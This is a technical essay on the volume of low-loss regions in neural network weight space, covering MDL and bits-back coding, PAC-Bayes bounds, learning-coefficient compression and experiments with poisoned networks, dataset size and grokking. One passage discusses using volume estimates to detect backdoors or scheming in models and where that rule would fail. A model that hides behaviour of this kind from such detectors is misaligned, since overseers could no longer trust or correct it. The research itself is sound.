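For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates vary with the cutoff at a slope consistent with N/2, about 15.5 million. The small ConvNeXt gave a similar result over the range where its estimates were regular. A purely quadratic cost function with no flat directions would give this slope. In LLC studies, by contrast, N/2 is an upper bound that estimates do not reach.

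One suggested explanation is that the KL divergence has fewer flat directions than the training loss. Another is that the Gaussian initialisation measure limits how much flat directions contribute to the volume. The second is hard to reconcile with the slope, because a direction limited only by the Gaussian has the same width at every cutoff, so it adds nothing to the slope and should bring the total below N/2.

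The first explanation cannot account for the ConvNeXt result either. Scherlis and Belrose measured the divergence on 1,024 images with ten classes. Each image has nine independent probabilities, so the rank of the Fisher matrix is at most 9,216. If the rank is constant near the anchor, the exponent is at most 4,608 by Ji and colleagues' result, whereas N/2 is 1.7 million.

The random-direction method itself probably produces the slope. In an example with two weights, x and y, and cost x², y is unused. Under a Gaussian measure, the probability of the strip |x| < √ε is proportional to √ε for small ε, so the true slope is 1/2. But the radius along almost every random direction is proportional to √ε, so the area estimate, which uses the squared radius, is proportional to ε. A finite sample of directions therefore gives a slope of 1, which is N/2 for N = 2 weights, once ε is small enough.

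The same happens with N weights. A few steep directions are enough to make the cost roughly quadratic along almost every random line, so r is proportional to √ε and rᴺ to ε^(N/2). The Gaussian weighting hardly changes this while r is small compared with the typical length of the initial weight vector. The true exponent λ can therefore be much lower than N/2 even when the measured slope is N/2. If it is lower, the random-direction method underestimates the volume by more at smaller cutoffs, and each tenfold reduction in ε increases the shortfall by N/2 − λ orders of magnitude.

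## Why a large volume might mean good generalisation

The usual reason to expect networks in large regions to generalise well is that they take fewer bits to describe. Suppose a sender must send the correct labels of the training examples to a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender can send a network's weights, followed by corrections to its mistakes. According to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Memorising the labels does not shorten the message, because the weights must then hold as much information as the labels do. A network that captures a pattern in the labels can shorten it, and the pattern should also hold for new examples.

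Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out how many bits each weight needs. The sender repeatedly halves the interval of possible values, writing one bit each time to indicate which half contains the weight. The sender stops when the interval fits inside the range that leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. If the possible values run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.3 takes 5 bits when it may vary by 0.05 either way, and 12 bits when it may vary by only 0.0005. Adding up the bits for all the weights gives −log₂ of the volume of a box around the network's weights, plus a constant, so doubling the volume reduces the total by one bit.

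They turned this count into a training method, flat minimum search, which adds an approximate bit count to the training error. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell which side of a line a point lies on. The noise makes an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten normally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, and ten trained by flat minimum search from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The task requires only one hidden unit, and flat minimum search switched off the others. This pruning may explain the improvement just as well as the larger volume does.

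### The bits-back argument

A box is a poor fit for a region that lies at an angle to the weight axes. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, had already described a scheme that, in principle, works for a region of any shape. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution P over weights, the prior, and then proceed as follows:

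1. The sender trains the network and obtains a distribution Q, which covers the acceptable weight settings.
2. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise setting from Q.
3. The sender transmits this setting in a code based on P, followed by the corrections to the network's outputs.
4. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm and obtains Q.
5. From Q and the chosen setting, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

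The random bits could encode a separate message, which the receiver now has as well. We therefore subtract their number from the number of bits used to send the weights, which leaves a net length equal to the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

In the earlier example, two weights have a standard normal prior, one weight is unused, and the other must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. If the sender specifies the second weight to 20 binary places, encoding it takes about 22.05 bits. The region contains about 210,000 values at this resolution, so picking one uses 17.68 random bits, which the sender gets back. The net code length is 4.37 bits, which is −log₂ of 0.048, the region's prior probability. Ten more binary places would add ten bits to both the code and the amount the sender gets back. The unused weight adds nothing to the net length, because the sender picks it from the same distribution that the code uses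 and gets every bit back.

The same result holds for any region S. Let Q be the prior restricted to S, so that Q equals P/P(S) inside the region and zero outside. Then ln(Q/P) equals −ln P(S) at every point of S, and so does its average:

KL(Q‖P) = −ln P(S) nats, or −log₂ P(S) bits.

If the prior is the initialisation measure, P(S) is the local volume. Of all distributions confined to S, the prior restricted to S has the smallest KL divergence from the full prior. Scherlis and Belrose instead use a uniform distribution over S, so the divergence in their version depends on the region's ordinary volume and the average size of the weights in it.

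The corrections add the average loss multiplied by the number of examples to the message's length. With 50,000 examples, lowering the average loss by 0.01 nats shortens the corrections by 500 nats. This makes the whole message shorter unless the lower-loss network's region is more than 10²¹⁷ times less probable than the other network's.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by training a network with 521 weights on 105 peptide molecules to predict how effective each molecule would be. When they trained it without a penalty, its squared error on 420 other molecules was 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. With the description length as a penalty, the ratio fell to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 they got with carefully tuned weight decay.

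Hinton and van Camp had to introduce the penalty gradually to get this result. A useless network that predicted the average for every molecule had the shortest description, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing weights. With so few examples, a better fit shortened the description of the errors by less than the length needed to describe the weights.

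### A bound on the test error

MDL is a principle for choosing models, and a short description does not by itself guarantee a low test error. PAC-Bayes bounds do give a guarantee, and it contains the same cost. Their logic is easiest to follow for a list of separate networks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the test error of a network chosen in advance exceeds its error on n independent training examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). If network h has prior probability P(h), allow it a failure probability of δP(h). The chance that any network on the list fails is then at most δ, and solving for t gives

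t = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

A network with a low prior probability may therefore have a larger gap between training and test error.

In continuous weight space, every single setting has probability zero. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, extended the argument to distributions over networks. A standard later form states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

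average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)],

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. One has to fix P before seeing the data, but as McAllester emphasises, the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. If Q is the prior restricted to a region, KL(Q‖P) is −ln P(S), so a larger region has a smaller possible gap.

With 50,000 independent examples, a gap of 0.1 allows 2 × 50,000 × 0.1² = 1,000 nats under the square root. The logarithm accounts for 9 of them when δ = 0.05, so the region's prior probability must be at least e^(−991), or about 1 in 10⁴³⁰. Beyond 100,000 nats, which corresponds to a prior probability of about 1 in 10^43,000, the permitted gap exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can be higher than 1.

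The bound limits the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. Hinton and van Camp's useless network had a short description length and therefore a tight bound, but it did equally badly on the training molecules and new ones. A large region is useful only if the training error in it is low.

### How the measured volumes compare

Scherlis and Belrose trained a small ConvNeXt on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their estimates of its local volume are on the order of 1 in 10^1,000,000, which is 2.3 million nats. With that figure, the formula gives a permitted gap of 4.8, far into the vacuous range. Describing the region also doesn't compress the labels. With ten equally common classes, sending all 50,000 labels directly would take only 115,000 nats, a twentieth of what the weights require.

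The region's true probability may be much higher, since the random-direction method underestimates the volume. An underestimate only loosens the bound, so the bound still holds if the estimate has no other error. But the probability would have to be almost a million orders of magnitude higher than estimated to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published the first non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights rather than on zero, so the weights' positions raised the bound only by how far they had moved during training. They adjusted Q, a Gaussian with its own width for each weight, to minimise the bound. Later researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for larger image networks and for language models, often by compressing the network first, or by using part of the training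 data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. These results support the general logic of PAC-Bayes, but they do not show that the region around an ordinarily trained network is large enough under the initialisation measure.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data, even when the compressed size includes the bits needed to encode the parameters. Failing to compress the labels of a small image collection therefore does not mean that deep networks compress badly in general.

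### Thirty-nine bits per weight

Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M, 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁸ × log₂ 10, or about 1.2 billion bits. The model has about 30.5 million weights, so this averages 39 bits per weight. Yet storing each weight as a 16-bit number takes only 488 million bits, even though that specifies the network completely and the region allows some imprecision.

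Pythia works well with 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits, so the 39 bits cannot literally be the precision a weight needs. At that precision, a weight near the centre of its initial Gaussian would have to be correct to within about two trillionths of a standard deviation.

One reason for the excess is that the estimate is a lower bound on the volume, which makes it an upper bound on the number of bits. Another is that trained weights may lie far out in the initialisation Gaussian, where the prior probability is very low. For the same small tolerance, a weight z standard deviations from zero needs about 0.72z² more bits than a weight at zero. That is 6.5 more bits at three standard deviations and 26 more at six. The 16-bit file does not need these extra bits because it amounts to a different prior, which gives every 16-bit pattern the same probability. Scherlis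 and Belrose do not measure how much each effect contributes.

The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even 1.2 billion bits is only 0.004 bits per token. One cannot simply insert this figure into a PAC-Bayes bound, so its small size does not establish that the bound for Pythia would be tight.

The bound requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. The permitted gap would be 0.037 if every token were still counted as an example, and 1.7 if each sequence of 2,048 tokens were counted as one, which would give about 146 million examples. The bound also assumes an error between 0 and 1, while the usual loss for language models has no upper limit. The region contains networks whose outputs stay close to Pythia's on 20 texts, but nobody has measured their average loss on the training data, which is the first term of the bound.

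### Compression and the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent λ with which the volume shrinks as the cutoff falls, can also be interpreted as a description length. Urdshals and colleagues derive it from a two-part code, where the sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with it, with no refund of random bits. Both parties prepare a finite list of models so that every network's output distribution is within KL divergence ε of one on the list. The code length for each model is −log of the fraction of weight space that gives nearly the same outputs.

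A smaller ε makes the model more expensive but the data cheaper. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the total cost for n examples is roughly λ ln(1/ε) + nε, which is lowest at ε = λ/n. The best tolerance therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the model's cost grows like λ ln n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind achieves

excess length = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

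The excess is relative to a code based on the true distribution of the data. The value of m is greater than 1 when the volume formula has a logarithmic factor. A network with 10,000 weights and no redundancy has λ = 5,000, so the leading term is about 54,000 nats for 50,000 examples. With λ = 500, it is about 5,400 nats. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

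Urdshals and colleagues then compared LLC estimates with practical compression in Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps, they limited the weights to a range that kept the loss as low as possible, then rounded them to evenly spaced values. They measured compressibility by the smallest number of these values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over long stretches of training, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC. Linear fits explained at least 98% of its variance, although they left out some checkpoints.

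Other kinds of compression gave weaker evidence:

| Change to the model | Result as the estimated LLC rises |
|---|---|
| Rounding to a grid | The model needs more values, almost linearly over much of training |
| Replacing matrices by products of smaller ones | The model mostly needs more parameters, but Pythia-6.9B levels off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | The tolerable noise mostly falls |
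| Noise of equal size for all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads | Curves too irregular for a comparison |

For most of the models, the LLC estimate and the number of grid values both rise steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues report that they get similar curves when they plot the number of grid values against the training step. The correlation could therefore arise because both quantities grow with training, even if neither determines the other.

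The sampler settings, nβ = 30 and a tie to the anchor of strength γ = 300, also allow another explanation. If most curvatures are well below 10, the estimate behaves largely like the trace of the Hessian. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ acts like noise with variance Δ²/12, which for small Δ raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the trace. Networks with a higher trace would therefore need finer grids, whatever the volume of their regions.

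The theoretical link between the LLC and rounding is also loose. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volume of one grid cell with that of the region and derive that each weight needs about (λ/N) × log₂(1/ε) bits. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds, so for 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5 the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but any grid in their experiments takes at least one. A cell can have less volume than the region and still extend beyond it in the steep directions. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of grid values, while they fit one to the number itself.

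### Where the argument is weak

The description length of a network depends on the prior, even though its behaviour does not. In the earlier two-weight network, the region around (1, 1) takes 4.5 nats to describe and the region around (10, 0.1) takes 18.4, although both points give the same function. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber present their method as not needing a good weight prior, but their interval of possible weight values works like a uniform prior.

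PAC-Bayes partly solves this problem. Its bound holds for every Q at once, so one can choose the rescaled copy with the largest region or let Q cover many copies. For a network with three layers of 512 units, including every reordering of the units would reduce the KL term by about 8,060 nats if their regions do not overlap. This is eight times the budget in the worked case, but far less than the millions of nats in the ConvNeXt estimate.

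The bound applies directly to a distribution over networks rather than to one network, as Dekel and Dvijotham point out in their lecture notes, *PAC-Bayes Analysis*. A typical network in the region may behave differently from the anchor. In high dimensions, almost all the ordinary volume of a star domain lies close to its edge. For the 4,810-weight digit network, only about 1 part in 10²¹ of the volume is more than 1% of the way from the edge to the anchor. The bound therefore mostly describes networks near the cutoff.

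Dekel and Dvijotham add that the bound can be converted into a bound for a single network. A KL region would help with this conversion. By Pinsker's inequality, if two networks differ by an average of 0.01 nats on new inputs, the average probabilities they give to the correct label differ by at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.071. A guarantee for typical networks in the region would then apply to the anchor, weakened by about 7 percentage points. This requires the divergence to stay that low on new inputs, not only on those that define the region. A loss region doesn't support this conversion, because its networks may disagree widely on new inputs.

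The bound also puts no lower limit on the gap, so a network in a small region may generalise very well. In Fan and colleagues' experiment with 60 training digits, the networks in the smaller regions had higher test accuracy. With 60 examples, the bound is vacuous for any region whose negative log volume exceeds 120 nats, or 52 orders of magnitude. It gives no reason to prefer a network of either kind unless that network's region is larger than this threshold.

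A function can have a short description even if it occupies a small region of weight space. A few lines of code can generate millions of weights that must all be precise. Addition modulo 97 takes one line to define, yet Fan and colleagues found that the volume shrank steadily as networks learned to generalise on this task. A sender can also transmit the labels without sending the weights. If both parties train identical networks on the labels already sent, the sender can use their shared predictions to encode the next label. The total message can then be short even if the final network occupies a tiny region. Volume measures only how briefly one can describe a network by giving its approximate position in weight space, and other descriptions may be shorter.

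Fan and colleagues mention another reason to expect flat minima to generalise. Changing a classifier's weights moves the boundaries between its classes. If the training loss stays low under many such changes, the boundaries are probably far from the training examples, and the network should treat similar new inputs the same way. This argument doesn't involve counting bits or need a prior, but the rescaling objection still applies to it.

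## Volumes measured in trained networks

If a large region means a short description, then among networks that fit the same training examples, those in larger regions should do better on new examples. Testing this requires networks that fit the training examples but generalise badly. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks, so researchers have made them on purpose.

### Poisoned networks

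Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned networks to minimise

(1 − β) × (average of −log p over the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set),

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The poison set contains extra examples from the same source as the training set, and β, the poison factor, is the share of each batch that comes from it. A poison example contributes 2.3 if its correct class gets probability 0.9, but only 0.01 if it gets 0.01. The network learns to be right on one set and wrong on the other, and it then gets many test examples wrong too.

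Networks that fit the training data but generalise poorly turned out to be easy to find. Huang and colleagues trained a network on the swiss roll task, which involves separating two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. They saved the weights after every tenth epoch (an epoch is one pass over the training set) and started poisoned training from each saved set. Each time, they found a nearby network that fitted the training points almost perfectly but classified fewer than 53% of test points correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The ordinary run passed close to all of these networks and ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

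They then varied β to get networks with a range of test accuracies, and measured the loss region around each in 3,000 random directions. They did ten runs for the swiss roll and four for the house numbers. Networks with lower test accuracy had shorter radii and smaller volumes, and the correlation was strong at various cutoffs.

Pictures of the swiss roll suggest why. The normal network's class boundary stays far from the training points. The poisoned network leaves many points on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a slight shift of the boundary misclassifies them.

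Huang and colleagues also designed a task in which the sensible solution is sharp. The two classes lie on rings, and a circle between the inner rings separates them. Training found the circle when the gap between those rings was wide, but found irregular boundaries that kept away from most of the points when the gap was narrow. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small volume around the circular solution, which they infer from the narrow gap and do not measure.

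Fan and colleagues poisoned networks in a simpler way, by adding mislabelled images to 6,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and training on the combined set. They measured the regions using the loss on only the correctly labelled images. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the original training set was enough to make the regions noticeably smaller. In a few CIFAR-10 runs with few mislabelled images, the region did not shrink. They attributed this to the network's low test accuracy and to errors in the volume estimate.

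Some of their runs with different seeds gave identical volumes, probably because they measured the radii too coarsely. They evaluated the loss 100 times along each direction. If the steps were equal, one step in the middle of the range would change the radius by 2%. In the MNIST network, which has 235,146 weights, a 2% change in radius changes the volume by about 2,000 orders of magnitude, so smaller differences could go unnoticed.

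Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test with KL regions, the initialisation measure and a larger network, the ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network again had the smaller region on 1,024 held-out CIFAR-10 images, none of them from the poison set. It also had the smaller region on the clean part of the training data, so the volume distinguished the two networks even on images where they behave alike.

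These results support the flat-minimum claim for networks that fit the same data. They are weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis, because there may be far more bad solutions than good ones. Ten thousand new images can be sorted into ten classes in 10^10,000 ways, nearly all of which get most of the images wrong. If each of these labellings had its own region as large as the one around a poisoned network, together the regions could offset a volume gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude, which is Huang and colleagues' lowest estimate for the house numbers. Nobody knows how many of these labellings a network can produce while still fitting the training set, or how large their regions would be.

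### Wrong labels without extra examples

A poisoned network has to fit more examples than a normal one, and it also has to fit wrong answers. Either difference could shrink its region. Bae and Jeong (2026) kept the number of examples fixed in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 2,461 weights to tell odd digits from even ones in 512 MNIST images, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They flipped each label with a probability of 0, 5, 15, 25 or 50%, and at 50% the labels are unrelated to the images. They kept only networks that classified every training image according to its label, flipped or not.

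Their measure of volume uses e^(−100 × loss) instead of a cutoff. At each distance from the trained network, they average this quantity over all directions, take the logarithm and divide by the number of weights to get the local entropy. A point with a loss of 0.001 counts for 0.9 in the average, and one with a loss of 0.1 for only 0.00005. A point counts even if the loss is high along the straight line between it and the trained network, so the measure also covers regions that a star domain leaves out.

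Sampling directions uniformly at random would miss most low-loss points here too. Bae and Jeong start with a large set of directions, gradually increase the preference for low loss, copy the directions that do well and vary the copies. They checked this method on a single-layer model whose local entropy they could calculate independently. As they increased the model from 40 to 320 weights, the estimates approached the result calculated for an infinitely large model.

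The more labels they flipped, the more steeply the local entropy fell just outside the trained network. The decline weakened farther out, and with the noisiest labels the entropy rose again over part of the range. Most of the difference therefore arises close to the trained network. They saw a similar pattern when they rearranged the labels of 512 points in a plane from large patches into a fine mixture, keeping the number of points in each class the same.

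So the arrangement of the labels affects the region even when the amount of data stays the same. But Bae and Jeong measured each network on the labels it had learned, including the wrong ones, while the poisoning experiments measured both kinds of network on the same correct examples. Their result therefore concerns how the data shape the landscape and does not compare good and bad solutions within one landscape.

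### Volume during training

Scherlis and Belrose expected local volume to fall during training, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. In Pythia 31M, the volume dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially.

The model improved at predicting text over the same period, so across stages of training, a smaller region goes with better performance. This is unsurprising for KL regions, because an untrained network's outputs contain little information and very many other weight settings give outputs that are about as uninformative. The flat-minimum claim can only apply to networks that fit their training data about equally well.

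Part of the decline may come from the weights growing, since the initialisation measure assigns less probability to regions farther from zero. If Pythia's typical weight grew from 1 to 1.1 standard deviations of the initial distribution, a small region that kept its shape would lose about 1.4 million orders of magnitude of probability, even though the network would be no more sensitive to changes in its weights.

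For much of training, the poisoned ConvNeXt network had a larger region than the normal one. Its loss was also worse on the training, validation and poison sets, and Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term was slowing its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its validation and poison losses diverged strongly, and its volume dropped below the normal network's. They interpret this as the point where the poisoned network began to overfit.

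Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour in models. But before the crossover at step 30,000, a rule that flags the network with the smaller region as the bad one would have picked the normal network. Their successful comparison also needed a normally trained network of the same architecture, which may not be available for a suspect model.

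### Networks trained on more data

Correctly labelled data can also shrink the region, and in that case the networks in smaller regions perform better. Fan and colleagues trained their MNIST network on sets ranging from 60 images to all 60,000. They computed the loss on only the 60 images and measured how far each network's weights could move in 500 random directions before this loss reached 0.1. They averaged the results over ten seeds, varying both the starting weights and the choice of images.

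Networks trained on only 60 images had by far the largest regions but much lower test accuracy than those trained on all 60,000. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 50 images had larger regions and lower accuracy (19.7% compared with 52.8%) than those trained on all 50,000.

The choice of flatness measure is unlikely to explain this. For MNIST, the shortest, average and longest radii were mostly greater for the networks trained on 60 images, whatever the cutoff. The length of training is also an unlikely cause, since training for many more epochs on MNIST changed the volumes only slightly. More likely, a network trained on 60 images can keep its class boundaries far from all of them. A network trained on 60,000 has to fit its boundaries between many more images, and some of these boundaries will pass close to the original 60.

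Fan and colleagues then enlarged the set on which they computed the loss. Networks trained on fewer images soon had no region to measure, because their loss on the unfamiliar images exceeded the cutoff. Among the rest, the networks trained on exactly the set used to compute the loss had the largest regions. This held at every size for MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house numbers and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), as the volume hypothesis predicts.

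For the image tasks, the region's longest measured radius was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. Each network was measured on its own training set. Fan and colleagues found α by fitting a straight line to log volume against log D and dividing its slope by the number of weights.

| Network and training method | α | Radius after a tenfold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
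|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, AdamW | −0.184 | 0.66 times | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | −0.145 | 0.72 times | 68.1%, 97.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional, AdamW | −0.085 | 0.82 times | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, AdamW | −0.339 | 0.46 times | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, AdamW | −0.234 | 0.58 times | 23.0%, 75.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected, AdamW | −0.375 | 0.42 times | 63.9%, 88.2% |

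For the first network, ten times as much data reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Within each task, the networks with higher test accuracy had exponents closer to zero. Fan and colleagues suggest that a training method that does well on new data already has a loss landscape close to the one unlimited data would give, so extra data changes the landscape less. The results for convolutional networks come from fewer seeds.

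The trend is better established than any particular exponent, because the exponents also depend on how Fan and colleagues measured the regions. For the first network, α changed from −0.184 to −0.265 when they lowered the cutoff to 0.01, and to −0.086 when they stopped scaling the random directions to the size of the weights. In a quadratic region around a network with zero loss, a lower cutoff would shorten every radius by the same factor and leave α unchanged. One possible explanation for the change with the cutoff is that networks trained on more data end with a slightly higher training loss, which leaves them less room below a low cutoff.

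### Exceptions to the trend

In the swiss roll and modular arithmetic tasks, training did not always find the networks with the largest regions, but these exceptions appeared only with larger training sets. Neither task showed a power law. The volumes varied about as much between seeds as between dataset sizes, so the exceptions are much less clear than the differences in the image tasks.

Adding data to the loss almost always shrank the region around a given network. Fan and colleagues found an exception in a network trained on an MNIST subset with unequal numbers of each digit. Its region was smaller when they computed the loss on a small balanced set than on the larger unbalanced training set, so the volume grew as they added examples.

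Mislabelled images shrank the regions much more than the same number of correctly labelled images did, which fits Fan and colleagues' view that most sharp minima generalise badly. An algorithm that searched only for small regions would therefore mostly find networks that generalise badly.

### Changing the optimiser instead of the data

Fan and colleagues found that, for a fixed training set, training methods that gave larger regions usually also gave better accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which modifies gradient descent to seek out flat areas, gave larger regions and modestly higher test accuracy than AdamW, the variant of Adam they usually used. The gains were greatest on the swiss roll with little training data. On MNIST, smaller batches also led to larger regions and higher accuracy.

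This is consistent with the dataset-size experiment, because the two comparisons involve different networks. Changing the optimiser or batch size selects among the solutions that training can reach from one dataset. Extra data add information that the small dataset lacks, so they lead to solutions that training on the small dataset would be very unlikely to find. Extra data also had a much larger effect. With 60 MNIST images, SAM raised test accuracy from 67.5% to 67.8%, while training on all 60,000 raised it to 97.7%.

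The pattern does not hold for every change of optimiser either. On MNIST, plain SGD generally ended in smaller regions than AdamW but had slightly higher test accuracy. Scherlis and Belrose had proposed that adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse because they partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. If so, SGD should end in larger regions than AdamW. The difference in accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points with the full dataset, so this is weak evidence against their proposal.

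Fan and colleagues also trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, on 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images and on 50 and 800 swiss-roll points. The relation between volume and test accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and dataset size, but it was strong for the networks trained on 11,000 MNIST images. Fan and colleagues suggest that flatness matters most when the dataset is large enough to represent the whole distribution but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy.

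### Volume during grokking

Some networks fit their training data quickly but start to generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking. It often occurs in modular arithmetic, where a network is trained on part of a table of sums and has to predict the rest. Fan and colleagues studied it in networks with one hidden layer that learned arithmetic modulo 97 from about a third of the data.

Extending training from 500 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose greatly. The region's volume fell steadily, even during the long period before test accuracy began to rise. With 31% and 30% of the data, the networks took longer to generalise, and their regions again shrank throughout training. The networks that generalised were thus in smaller regions than the ones that had only memorised, although the data and the optimiser were the same.

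The steady decline fits with earlier studies of these networks, which found that they build up a general method gradually and finally discard what they had memorised. It fits less well with another explanation that the two claims together might suggest, in which training would first land in one of many small regions that generalise badly, then wander until it found one of a few large regions that generalise well.

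Fan and colleagues consider the result consistent with the volume hypothesis, because training reaches the larger region first. However, volume does not explain why training then leaves that region for a smaller one. One possible cause is weight decay, which AdamW applies by default and which keeps changing the weights after the loss has almost stopped falling.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats grokking as a choice between several regions with near-zero loss. Given enough data, the posterior gives the most probability to the region with the lowest learning coefficient. That region need not be the largest at the cutoff of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used, so we cannot tell from their measurements which solution the theory predicts.

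### Networks with random weights

If simple functions occupy larger regions, volume should also differ between untrained networks. Teney and colleagues reported in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that popular architectures tend to compute simple functions when their weights are random. They measured complexity by the frequencies and compressibility of the networks' outputs, and found that larger weights and more layers went with more complex functions. EleutherAI tried to reproduce this with local volume, expecting both changes to give smaller regions.

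The networks had one to five additional layers and one of five activation functions. The weight scale ranged from about 0.32 to 3.2. For each set-up, EleutherAI drew 100 random networks and measured their KL regions at several cutoffs. Contrary to expectation, volume did not decrease with larger weights or more layers. Drawing the weights in other ways made no significant difference.

EleutherAI also trained the networks on modular addition and measured their volumes during training. The volumes generally fell, as in the other training experiments, but they did not predict which networks would learn. Networks with ReLU units and with GELU units, a smoother alternative, had similar volumes, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. The final volumes also correlated poorly with learning behaviour.

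Either the networks or the volume estimates could explain the missing trend. EleutherAI describes drawing plain random directions, which miss the long directions that contribute most of the volume. Adding layers also changes the number of weights, which makes the volumes harder to compare. Some architectures may also have more places elsewhere in weight space that give the same function. EleutherAI concluded that a single measure of complexity is unlikely to capture which functions an architecture favours.

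## Whether weights drawn at random generalise like trained ones

Measuring the region around one trained network does not show how much of weight space all the good solutions fill together. For a more direct test, researchers draw weights at random, keep only those that fit the training examples, and compare the test accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained by SGD. If the accuracies match, the architecture may be enough to explain generalisation, without any special tendency of SGD to find solutions that generalise.

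### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose describe a Bayesian version and a basin version of the hypothesis. In the Bayesian version, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a given setting of the weights depends only on its loss and its probability before training. They think this version is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy sampler from the work on learning coefficients, satisfies it in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs.

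In the basin version, the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's volume under the initialisation measure, though training may favour some weight settings over others within the region.

Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that most weight settings with zero training error generalise well. This definition, called the majority version here, does not refer to the training process.

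Explaining by volume why trained networks generalise requires the majority version and one of the other two. The explanation would fail if most solutions generalised well but training rarely reached them, or if training reached solutions roughly in proportion to their volume but most of them generalised poorly.

### Splitting the odds into volume and density

The equation from the first section splits the log odds of two outcomes into a volume term and a density term. To derive it, write the probability that training ends in region A as an integral over A:

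P(A) = ∫ f dμ = μ(A) × (average of f over A),

where μ is the initialisation measure and the density f is how many times likelier training has made each setting. Dividing by the same expression for another region B and taking logarithms gives the two terms. In the Bayesian version, f depends only on the loss, so the density term is zero for two regions with the same loss. Both regions need a low training loss for the comparison to be useful. Otherwise the density term becomes very large simply because training lowers the loss.

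Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. The loss has two valleys, separated by a ridge at 4. The low-loss settings form a strip 0.1 wide in the left valley and another 0.5 wide in the right, so the right strip has five times the volume. But gradient descent ends in the left valley whenever it starts below 4, which happens with probability 0.4. The odds in favour of the right strip are therefore 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, rather than the 5 given by the ratio of volumes.

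In this example, training makes the left strip 40 times as likely as at the start and the right strip 12 times as likely. In base-10 logarithms, the volume term is 0.70 and the density term is −0.52, which sum to 0.18. The weaker claim that volume outweighs density is therefore true here, but the basin version is false because the odds are not proportional to volume.

The odds that training ends in a given strip depend on how many starting points lead there. Scherlis and Belrose suggest, as future work, estimating the probability of drawing a starting point that leads to a given trained behaviour. This would test the hypothesis almost directly.

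### An unfair sampler in a quadratic bowl

Even in a single bowl-shaped valley, gradient descent does not sample the posterior. For example, if the loss for two weights, a and b, is ½(2a² + b²), the curvatures are 2 and 1. With very small steps, gradient descent then shrinks a in proportion to e^(−2t) and b in proportion to e^(−t), where t is training time.

If weights a and b both start with a standard deviation of 1, then at t = 3 the standard deviation of a is 0.0025 and that of b is 0.05. The ratio of the first to the second is 5%, and it keeps falling as training continues. Under the posterior for a large dataset, the ratio would be 71%, because each standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature.

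The points (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.071) have the same loss and almost the same probability before training, so they are almost equally likely under the posterior. Under gradient descent, however, the second point is about 10⁸⁸ times likelier than the first at t = 3.

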